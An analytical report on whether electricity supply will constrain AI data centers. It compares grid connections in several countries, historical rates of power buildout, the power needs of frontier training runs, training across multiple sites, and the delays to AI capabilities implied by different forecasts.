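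**The Netherlands** has enough power plants to meet demand in most hours, but too few power lines to deliver the electricity. By 2025, about 12,000 businesses were waiting for a new or larger grid connection. The regulator lets grid operators move some customers ahead in the queue, including those that relieve congestion or provide essential services, such as hospitals. Since 2024, national rules have allowed the largest data centers in only two areas, both in the north.

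Dutch grid operators offer non-firm contracts that guarantee power for 85 percent of the hours in a year, so they could cut a customer off for up to 1,314 hours. That is about 60 times the 22 hours that one American proposal assumes. A data center could accept such a contract only if it had its own power plant or used the power for work that can wait.

**France** has the best power supply of the four. Its nuclear plants helped it export a net 89 TWh in 2024, an average of about 10 GW, though it has much less to spare on cold winter evenings. The government has found 12 data center sites with land permits in place, and four near power stations that it says allow "almost immediate grid connection". A venture backed by the UAE's MGX fund plans a 1.4 GW campus near Paris, with the first part due in 2028. France could become a serious place to train large models, but it hasn't yet shown that its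 fast-track sites can get power at that scale.

In **Britain**, a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. Marciniak cites a London Assembly report that some housing developments in West London were told they might wait until 2037 for power, partly because data centers had taken the available capacity.

Britain's AI Growth Zones offer cheaper electricity, faster planning decisions and grid connections up to five years sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues support the faster connections but consider electricity subsidies a waste, since a data center that can open on time should be profitable without them. Britain's grid operator has also stopped ranking projects by application date and now favors those that are ready to build. The reform has mainly covered power plants, so data centers will benefit less directly. The country's most powerful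 public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, uses only about 5 MW.

**South Korea** is a rich country with a strong chip industry, but it has fallen behind on power lines. No major AI site was publicly known to be running there by June 2026. More than half of its grid upgrades have been late in recent years, and a line to bring power from the east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind its original 2019 date. In 2024 the city of Hanam refused permission for a key substation on that route, and the utility could go ahead only after winning an appeal.

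### Whether American projects would move abroad

In the Carnegie model, one extra year of delay drops the United States from second place to fifth as a location for a 100 MW data center, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A data center of that size is too small for frontier training, so the ranking is better evidence about where companies would run finished AI models than about where they would train frontier ones.

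At Carnegie's average speeds, a data center approved in December 2026 would have its first chips running by October 2028 in the UAE and December 2028 in the United States. If the American site slipped by a year, the UAE's lead would grow to 14 months. If a long war also delayed the UAE site by a year, the lead would shrink back to two months, which hardly justifies the added risk.

Frontier training is harder to move abroad because a single run may soon need several gigawatts at one site, and no site outside the United States has reached 1 GW of power for computing hardware. A company would probably do better to fix the power supply at one of its American sites, where it may already have land, buildings and permits, than to start a foreign campus now.

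Security is another reason to keep training in the United States. A company that trains a model abroad has to protect its unreleased work from theft and the building from attack. Running finished models abroad carries some of the same risk, because the models have to be stored there, but the company can choose which ones to send. The US government can also refuse chip licenses for the Gulf, and it has good reason to keep the most capable systems in the country.

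AI deployment is likely to spread across countries even without a power shortage at home, because some countries require companies to process certain data locally and services such as live translation work better when the computers are close to the user. A shortage would give companies another reason to build deployment sites abroad first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor this, though mainly in democratic countries, and warn against relying too much on the Gulf.

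Chinese companies show that a lot of AI work can be done abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect them to lease about 4 GW of data centers overseas by 2029, double the 2026 level. Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. They have plenty of power at home, so they are probably going abroad mostly for better chips. American companies can already buy those chips, so they have less to gain from going abroad.

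Much longer delays in the United States could change this. If new sites there had to wait four or five years for power even with on-site generation, a company could build a gigawatt campus in Canada or France in the meantime. Both are allies, and neither faces the Gulf's risk of attack.

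## How fast nations have built electricity before

The United States could meet the AI demand in a mid-range forecast without building faster than it has in the past. Powering 50 GW of new data centers over five years would require American electricity generation to grow by about 1.6 percent a year, and it grew by almost 8 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. But in the highest current forecast, data centers add 84 GW in a single year, and the country has never sustained growth that fast.

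These past rates can serve as a base rate, meaning how fast something has happened in comparable cases. The table gives generation in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kWh.

| Case | Growth in generation per year | Average generation added per year | Average capacity added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–1973 | 7.8% | 67 TWh | 13 GW to 1970, then 31 GW to 1975 |
| United States, gas boom, 2000–2004 | 1.1% | 42 TWh | 38 GW |
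| United States, 2005–2023 | 0.2% | 6 TWh | 12 GW |
| France, 1980–1990 | About 5% | About 15 TWh | About 4 GW, nuclear only |
| China, 2000–2025 | About 8% | About 350 TWh | About 140 GW |

The American generation figures come mostly from EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* and, for 1973, EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2012). The capacity figures come from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) and measure plants' maximum output after subtracting retirements. The French and Chinese figures are approximate.

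### The United States

Household appliances drove much of the postwar growth. Electricity use per home more than doubled in the 1950s, and refrigerators, water heaters and televisions accounted for over half the increase, according to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*. Demand rose so steadily with the economy that utilities could order plants years ahead. Most utilities were regulated monopolies that could charge customers for what they built, plus a profit, so they took little risk. They also faced no federal environmental reviews until NEPA took effect in 1970.

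Even so, the grid was under strain by the late 1960s, when utilities began asking customers to save electricity, according to Works in Progress. Demand then nearly stopped growing. Utilities' output rose 8.6 percent from 1971 to 1972 but only 0.4 percent from 1973 to 1974, after an oil embargo, higher prices and a recession, according to the Bureau of Power's *National electric power production, generating capacity, and fuel consumption*. Capacity still grew fastest from 1970 to 1975, because utilities kept opening plants they had ordered when demand was rising quickly.

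The gas boom had different causes. According to EIA (2014), deregulation let independent companies build plants and sell into wholesale markets, and they built almost nothing but gas. Gas plants were cheap, quick to build and fairly easy to site, and the pipeline network was expanding, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011). Developers added more capacity in 2002 than in any year since. The total was 58 GW, including 57 GW of gas, according to the magazine Carolina Country.

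Nobody had guaranteed the demand for those plants. Total capacity grew by 19 percent from 2000 to 2004, while generation grew by only 4 percent. Developers had designed combined-cycle plants to run 50 to 70 percent of the time, but the plants ran only about 34 percent of the time in 2003. Several of the companies behind the boom went bankrupt. The net increase in capacity fell from 57 GW in 2002 to about 14 GW in 2004, according to *Electric Power Annual 2010* (2011).

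The United States generated 4,170 TWh of electricity in 2023, according to EPRINC's *U.S. electricity production and prices*, only about 3 percent more than in 2005. EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) explains that more efficient equipment and a shift from manufacturing to services had offset growth in population and the economy. Slow construction in those years may mostly reflect weak demand, as Epoch AI argues, but it left the country with a smaller industry. In 2014, EIA projected that developers would add less than 9 GW a year from 2017 to 2022, and manufacturers had no reason to keep factories open for a boom.

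Growth has since returned, and generation reached a record 4,430 TWh in 2025, up 2.8 percent (Peterson, *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*, 2026). From 2023 to 2025, generation grew by an average of about 130 TWh a year. Generation in August 2026 was 6.8 percent higher than a year earlier (EIA, *Electricity Monthly Update*, 2026), but weather can cause much of the change in a single month.

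### France and China

France got much of its electricity from imported oil when prices soared in 1973. The next year its government committed to a rapid expansion of nuclear power. The state-owned utility EDF ordered reactors in batches from one manufacturer, Framatome, which had licensed an American design. They built 34 reactors of about 900 MW each to nearly the same plans, then moved on to larger models. EDF connected 15 reactors to the grid in 1980 and 1981, adding more than 13 GW. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about a quarter in 1980 to three-quarters in 1990.

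The French government could build nuclear plants quickly because it controlled the utility, helped it borrow and gave local opponents few ways to stop a plant, although protesters did defeat one at Plogoff, in Brittany. In the United States, the Vogtle project in Georgia started without a finished design and had no series of identical orders to keep suppliers busy.

Relative to population, France's 4 GW a year would be about 25 GW a year in the United States today. But France's first reactors opened several years after the government's decision, so even a similar US program would add little before the 2030s. EDF also overestimated demand and had surplus electricity, which it exported and used for electric heating.

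China is the only case larger than the United States in absolute terms. Its generation grew by about 12 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, as new factories and cities used power almost as soon as plants could supply it. State-owned companies built coal plants to a few standard designs with loans from state banks, and the country's equipment factories grew along with the orders. Environmental enforcement was weak for much of that period. Construction has since moved toward cleaner sources, which rose from 25 percent of capacity in 2010 to 62 percent by May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026).

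In an often-cited comparison, OpenAI says China added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW. The American figure does not subtract retirements, which reduce the net increase to 41 GW.

Both countries built more in 2025. American developers added 53 GW, or 50 GW after retirements. Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) reports that China's capacity grew by 16.1 percent to 3,890 GW, which implies an increase of about 540 GW. China's capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), so it grew by about 270 GW in ten months. The United States added 18 GW in the first four months of 2026.

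China's lead is smaller in electricity produced than in capacity. Wind and solar made up 47 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 percent of its power that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average Chinese plant produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output from January to October 2026. That is 214 hours less than a year earlier and about a third of the hours in the period.

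### What AI would require

Data centers don't draw their full power all the time. If 50 GW of new AI data centers used 85 percent of it on average, they would need:

50 GW × 0.85 × 8,760 hours ≈ 372 TWh a year

That is 8.4 percent of American generation in 2025, or growth of about 1.6 percent a year over five years. The same calculation works for larger forecasts:

| New data centers over five years | Generation needed by the end | Average increase per year | Growth rate |
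|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 372 TWh | 74 TWh | 1.6% |
| 100 GW | 745 TWh | 149 TWh | 3.2% |
| 240 GW, the total implied by SemiAnalysis's forecast | 1,787 TWh | 357 TWh | 7.0% |

All three growth rates are below the postwar average, even before allowing for on-site plants, which would supply some of this power without using the grid. But the rates leave out growth in all other demand.

SemiAnalysis's forecast looks much harder to meet in its final year. The 84 GW added in 2030 would need about 625 TWh, which is 14 percent of U.S. generation in 2025, or about 11 percent of the higher generation expected if the forecast holds until 2030. Both figures exceed the 8.6 percent growth that American utilities managed in 1972. China's generation grew by about 15 percent in both 2003 and 2004, but it was then at most half of what the United States generates now.

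New data centers take time to fill with chips, so some of the 625 TWh would come later, though the total increase would be the same.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Postwar growth in US electricity demand looks more impressive as a percentage than in absolute terms. In *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, Ritchie points out that growth of 8 to 10 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s added only about 40 TWh annually. Growth of 3.5 percent a year in the 2030s would add 150 to 250 TWh annually, which the country has never sustained.

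EIA's figures, taken at five-year intervals, show the fastest postwar growth from 1965 to 1970, at about 95 TWh a year. The recorded increase from 1985 to 1990 is larger, but much of it comes from EIA starting to count independent power producers in 1989. Powering 50 GW of AI data centers would require growth at more than three-quarters of the 1965 to 1970 pace, and SemiAnalysis's five-year total would require almost four times that pace.

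Absolute amounts can also mislead, because the American economy is about four times as large as in 1973 and can afford to build more plants each year. But money doesn't immediately produce turbines or trained electricians, and the industries that supply them have served a market that barely grew for most of the past two decades.

The 53 GW added in 2025 was close to the 2002 record, but most of it was solar panels and batteries. At PJM's current ratings, with batteries credited at half their maximum output, it comes to about 15 GW of accredited capacity. The plants added in 2002 would come to about 40 GW, well over twice as much, assuming that two-thirds of the gas capacity was combined-cycle.

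The postwar buildout also served homes and businesses across the country, while AI demand is concentrated at a few very large sites. New supply isn't necessarily near that demand. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) reports that about half of planned clean capacity is in Texas, California and Arizona, and about half of planned fossil capacity is in Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania. Of those five states, only Pennsylvania is in PJM's territory.

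American utilities have supplied a huge new customer quickly at least once before. In 1952 a group of them formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to power the uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, where SB Energy now plans its campus. Its two coal plants, totaling about 2.4 GW, both started operating in 1955. The federal government was the customer and treated the work as a national security matter, and the plants didn't need the environmental permits they would need today.

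Environmental law can't explain all of the slowdown, because the gas boom came three decades after Congress passed NEPA and the Clean Air Act. Equipment is a bigger difference, and Taylor and Reolfi list turbine supply among the main obstacles to a new gas boom. Developers seem committed to their projects, since they canceled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil plants planned at the start of 2025, compared with 13.1 GW of 282 GW of clean power.

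### The growth that history supports

A reasonable low estimate is the 95 TWh a year that the country added in the late 1960s, equal to about 2 percent of today's generation. The gas boom suggests a high estimate of 155 TWh a year, or 3.5 percent. Developers added about 25 GW of combined-cycle plants a year during the boom, which would have produced 110 to 155 TWh more each year if they had run as much as intended. The recent average of 130 TWh a year falls between the two estimates, so the range doesn't depend only on conditions that no longer exist.

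That would be enough for 65 to 105 GW of new data centers over five years if nobody else used more power. If other demand grew by 1 percent of current generation a year, about 35 to 75 GW would be left for data centers. A 50 GW expansion fits within that range, but 100 GW would require supply to grow faster than it did during the gas boom, or other demand to grow much more slowly. These estimates cover annual energy, so a region could stay within them and still be short of accredited capacity on its hottest afternoon or coldest morning.

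## Whether power limits frontier training or mainly deployment

A power shortage would probably reduce deployment, the running of finished models for users, before it reduced frontier training. Final training runs use a small share of AI companies' computing, and the largest sites can still supply far more power than a frontier run needs. That margin could be gone by mid-2028, and the largest runs might then have to be spread across several sites.

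### What sets a training run's power

A training run consists of a certain number of calculations. The power it needs depends on how long the company is willing to wait for them and how much computing its hardware gets from each unit of energy:

power = training compute ÷ (run length × computation per unit of energy)

EPRI estimates that xAI trained its Grok 3 model with about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, in a data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. The run may have lasted about 120 days. At full power, it would have used 432 GWh, or one joule for roughly every 260 billion operations. To finish in 60 days with the same kind of chips, xAI would have needed 300 MW.

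The formula also works for growth rates. In EPRI's August 2025 forecast, training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as it has since 2018, while efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. The lower figure averages two estimates of past progress in chips. The higher one also includes a switch to less precise arithmetic that doubles efficiency over five years. Runs also get 10 to 20 percent longer each year, which spreads the energy over more days.

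| Case | Calculation | Growth in power per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gains in efficiency and run length | 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) | 2.3-fold |
| Slow gains in both | 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) | 2.9-fold |

EPRI's simulation, which also varies the growth in compute, gives a central estimate that the power needed for a single training run will grow 2.6-fold a year. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, a run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, though EPRI considers the high end less achievable. It expects growth in compute to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s.

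Power has historically grown a little more slowly, at 2.2-fold a year, partly because frontier runs were getting about 50 percent longer each year. Many now last around 100 days, and competition limits how much longer they can get. EPRI cites an estimate that a run lasting more than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and methods. Still, a company with half the power it wanted could train the same model in 200 days instead of 100, so a shortage might delay a model without making it smaller.

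### Whether one site is still enough

The record for computing hardware power at a single site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, according to Epoch AI, and New Carlisle has since passed 1 GW. EPRI's forecast includes cooling, so it should be compared with a site's total power. The table estimates total power using Epoch AI's default multipliers and applies EPRI's central growth rate from January 2025.

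| Date | Largest site, built or planned | Total power of the site | Forecast for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1.2 GW | 0.6 GW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 2.1 GW | 0.8 GW |
| May 2028 | Microsoft's Fairwater campus, Wisconsin | 2.7 GW | 2.5 GW |

The largest site now has about twice the power that a frontier training run should need, but almost none of that margin is left by May 2028. That date is uncertain because a run would need only about 1.4 GW by then at the slow end of EPRI's range, but about 3.6 GW at the fast end, which no known site could supply.

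The planned sites also fall behind the recent trend of doubling every ten months. Going from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of computing hardware to Fairwater's 2,263 MW would take 19 months, a doubling time of about 17 months. The trend implies a 4 GW site in July 2028, which therefore looks unlikely. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so others could still appear, but they would have to be built unusually fast.

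Computing capacity is growing faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. The record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI. But companies rarely give a whole site to one training run, and they use much of the capacity for experiments. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

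### How companies divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, comes after a much longer process of testing ideas at smaller scales, generating synthetic data and training models the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They found shares of 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

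Three companies are a small sample, and two of them are far from the frontier. The shares also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending.

OpenAI also has to serve its users. Its capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running trained models). If a tenth of the R&D half still went to final training runs, they would use about 95 MW of the 1.9 GW on average. Doing a year's worth of that training in a single 100-day run would take about 350 MW, or 18 percent of the total.

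The explorer's estimates for the five developers it tracks are in millions of Nvidia H100-equivalents. The last column compares them with the roughly 16 million operating worldwide, an estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
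| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

Together, the five labs used about 38 percent of the world total. The 16 million figure is based on the assumption that chips start work three months after their sale. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to 12 million and the five labs' share rises to about half. The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements.

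### Who would go without

If a shortage had cut OpenAI's 1.9 GW of power by 20 percent, the company could have taken the whole loss from deployment, which would have shrunk by 40 percent and left research intact. If it had protected only the final training run, everything else would have shrunk by about 25 percent. Either cut would have hurt, but the final training run would have kept all its power.

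A lab can also get compute from another company. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Much of a shortage would fall first on companies that can't pay such prices. Labs have also been willing to sacrifice products. *GPT 6*, a page that follows that model's development, quotes OpenAI in April 2026 on the need to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies", despite its fondness for the video generator Sora.

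Limits on deployment can also slow training, because deployment pays for it. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. A lab that turned away 40 percent of its users' requests would find it harder to pay for its next data center and might lose customers to a rival with more power.

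I expect the revenue lost by cutting deployment to matter more over several years than over one training run. A lab can drop its least profitable uses first and raise prices on the rest, so revenue should fall less than computing does. Rental prices for AI chips have already risen about 30 percent this year. Investors can also cover a temporary loss. But a lab can't keep cutting deployment year after year and still afford ever larger training runs.

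AI research now uses a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results, and each attempt requires running the model. Generating synthetic data also requires inference, as would the automated researchers that OpenAI wants to build. An across-the-board cut in inference would therefore slow research.

A lab short of compute can limit customers' use and keep its own agents running, rather than cut everything equally. But this gets harder as research and training take up a larger share of its compute. If they used 60 percent, protecting all of it from a 20 percent shortage would cut deployment in half. Anthropic may already be in roughly that position, since most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A severe shortage would then cut into experiments,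 even if the final training run still went ahead.

Power is also tied to a place, so turning off chatbots in one state doesn't supply electricity to a training campus in another. But inference doesn't need a large connected cluster, so companies can usually send customers' requests to smaller sites and reserve the biggest campus for training. However, cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the labs may be unable to switch the chips used for this to research. Those chips provided roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025.

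A 1 GW campus can't power a 2 GW training run even if all its other work moves elsewhere, so this objection is the strongest of the three for the very largest models. Labs will also become less able to get around power limits by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs that together start with 20 percent of that compute and grow a third faster than the total reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. If four companies each ran a 4 GW training run in 2030, they would need 16 GW, about a third of the 50 GW that EPRI forecasts for all American AI.

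### Training across several sites

The usual way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and part of each batch of data. Each site calculates how the model should change, and the sites combine their results before starting the next batch. This works as long as exchanging the results takes much less time than calculating them.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests the idea with a hypothetical 10 GW training run. The design links 23 sites beside gas plants in the eastern United States with 4,800 km of fiber to train a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the data takes about another 0.2 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run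 would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build.

Frontier labs already split training runs across clusters, apparently over fairly short distances. EPRI reports that Google trained Gemini models in several metropolitan areas, without disclosing how far apart they were, and has built clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. According to Lockwood, OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also classifies GPT-4.5 as trained at many locations, and Grok 3 as trained at one.

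The published long-distance results are for tests and smaller models. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working on one training job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company also uses the link to move many kinds of work between sites, so the link doesn't prove that a frontier run has spanned both.

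Another approach is to exchange results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for many steps and then reports only how far its parameters have moved. For M sites, the combined change is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the shared parameters at the start, and θ_m is the parameters site m ended up with. A central program uses Δ to update the shared model. A newer version doesn't wait for every site. It combines the updates that have arrived, giving more weight to sites that processed more data, and late sites catch up afterward.

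Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four American regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In separate tests with Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 percent, nearly matching the 64.4 percent from ordinary training. These models are far smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example, which has 72 trillion parameters. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), simulated failures among millions of chips but ran its real experiments on thousands.

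The method could be especially useful with non-firm power. If the grid operator cuts off one site, the others can keep training, much as they would after a hardware failure. With eight equal sites, losing one would slow the run by about an eighth instead of stopping it. Nobody appears to have designed the method for this purpose, but it would make power interruptions much less disruptive to training than they are now.

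Linking sites could relax the single-site limit considerably. OpenAI uses both Fairwater Wisconsin and Abilene. The planned Wisconsin campus and Abilene's present capacity would together have about 3.9 GW of total power, close to the low end of EPRI's forecast for 2030. A 10 GW run would need several more sites of that size.

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't relax the limit on total power. Epoch AI's design relies on plants that are idle most of the year, such as one in Maryland with about 800 MW to spare. That plant runs in the hours of highest demand, when PJM is already short of capacity, so a data center using its output would have to cut back then. Splitting a run also adds engineering work, more equipment that can fail, and permits for fiber across several states, so Epoch AI expects companies to build large campuses first. It doesn't expect training over the ordinary internet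 to reach a frontier amount of compute this decade (Epoch AI).

### Whether power has already delayed a frontier run

Outsiders can rarely tell whether power limits frontier training, because labs seldom explain their training schedules. Epoch AI quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would probably build "bigger clusters than we currently can" if it could get the energy. This suggests that a lack of energy kept Meta's clusters smaller than it wanted, but he didn't identify a training run that started late or had to shrink.

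OpenAI's experience in early 2026 suggests the opposite. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was using the first site in Abilene to train what he thought would be the best model in the world, according to *GPT 6*. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had about 211 MW of computing hardware that January, a third of what New Carlisle had in February. Cooling brings the total to roughly 300 MW, almost exactly what EPRI's central forecast implies for a frontier training run at the time. So OpenAI was keeping up with the trend at a site much smaller than the largest, though it might have used a bigger one if it had been available.

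## How much delay a power shortfall would cause

A US power shortfall of tens of gigawatts in 2030 would probably delay new AI capabilities by a few months, or by about a year if scarcer compute also slowed research. The delay would be fairly short because chips and training methods would keep improving even if power grew more slowly than planned. Growth in computing has slowed since 2023, but chip production and budgets explain the slowdown better than electricity does.

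### From gigawatts to months

Forecasters often track AI progress by effective compute, which is the computing a developer would need to get the same result with a fixed set of older methods. Three yearly multiples determine its growth:

effective compute growth = power growth × hardware efficiency growth × algorithmic progress

Power growth is the increase in electricity available to AI chips. Hardware efficiency is how much computing a chip does per unit of energy. Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that achieves the same capability with less computing.

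Suppose power doubles every year, efficiency grows 1.4-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 8.4-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(8.4) ≈ 3.2 years

| Case | Power | Efficiency | Algorithms | Time to a thousandfold gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 3.2 years | |
| Power slows | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.1 years | 10 months |
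| Power and algorithms slow | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 5.3 years | 25 months |

AI chips worldwide needed about 30 GW of power at the end of 2025. After four years, that would reach 480 GW if it doubled annually, but only 86 GW if it grew 1.3-fold a year. With these illustrative inputs, power would be 82 percent below that doubling trend, which would delay capabilities by ten months.

The same arithmetic converts a shortfall on a particular date into months:

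delay = 12 × ln(planned power ÷ available power) ÷ ln(effective compute growth)

In Epoch AI's test case of 100 GW of American AI demand in 2030, the grid could be up to 20 GW short, which would cause a delay of 1.3 months. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about 275 GW of American data centers by then. The grid might be unable to serve 165 GW of that, which would cause a delay of about five months. If algorithmic progress slowed as much as it does in the table, the delays would grow to roughly 3 and 13 months. On-site power plants would cover part of either shortfall, and labs would prioritize training, so the actual delays should be shorter.

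Current estimates of the three inputs are close to the illustrative ones. Power for the largest site has grown about 2.3-fold a year. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, or at least 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI puts efficiency gains at roughly 40 percent a year. OpenAI's figures imply about 34 percent, since its computing grew 17-fold in two years while its power grew 9.5-fold.

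Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate it at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent range from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The evaluation group METR uses 5-fold a year in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

If power grows 2.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, a drop to 1.3-fold power growth delays the thousandfold gain by just over ten months. With METR's 5-fold estimate for algorithms, the delay is about eight months. More accurate inputs therefore hardly change the answer, and the main uncertainty is whether algorithmic progress would slow down too.

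### Published forecasts

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by then and would need about 6 GW. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips.

Power has since grown faster than the study projected. Its central estimate was that American AI data centers would have 30 GW in 2030, and they probably had about half of that by the end of 2025. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Reaching the forecast 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year since 2020, so the forecast could hold even if growth slowed considerably.

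In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, and each expansion takes longer to build. They estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Capabilities would be delayed by much less than five years, because chips and algorithms would improve in the meantime.

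Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect on capabilities directly. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. New ideas get harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing. The result is a simple rule:

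growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Under this rule, the illustrative slowdown in power would reduce algorithmic progress from 3-fold to about 1.9-fold a year, almost exactly the rate assumed in the last row of the table.

They applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate would come seven years later than it would without the slowdown, because more of the progress needed to reach it would have to happen after 2028.

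The experimental support is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. Time horizons rose with compute at a fairly constant rate, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that leveling off is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week time horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

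Progress since then suggests these delays are too long. The paper's baseline is a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) put the doubling time at four months. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 3.3-fold a year from 2018 to 2025 and about 4-fold a year in the last two of those years, but under the rule, that faster growth would shorten the doubling time only to about six months. Better algorithms or AI help with research probably account for much of the remaining speedup. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving software rapidly without more compute.

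In METR's February 2026 model, AI takes over a growing share of research. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and 2-fold in 2030, then growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Even with this slowdown, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032 in the median simulation. METR didn't run the model without the slowdown, so it gives no estimate of how much delay the slowdown causes. Most of the model's inputs are educated guesses.

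Nobody appears to have published a 2026 forecast that models power supply separately and estimates how it would affect when AI reaches given capabilities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists energy as one of several possible limits, along with chips, investment and hiring. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, measures compute in gigawatts but predicts that chipmaking machines will be the main limit. It forecasts growth from about 30 GW worldwide at the start of 2026 to 370 GW by 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold.

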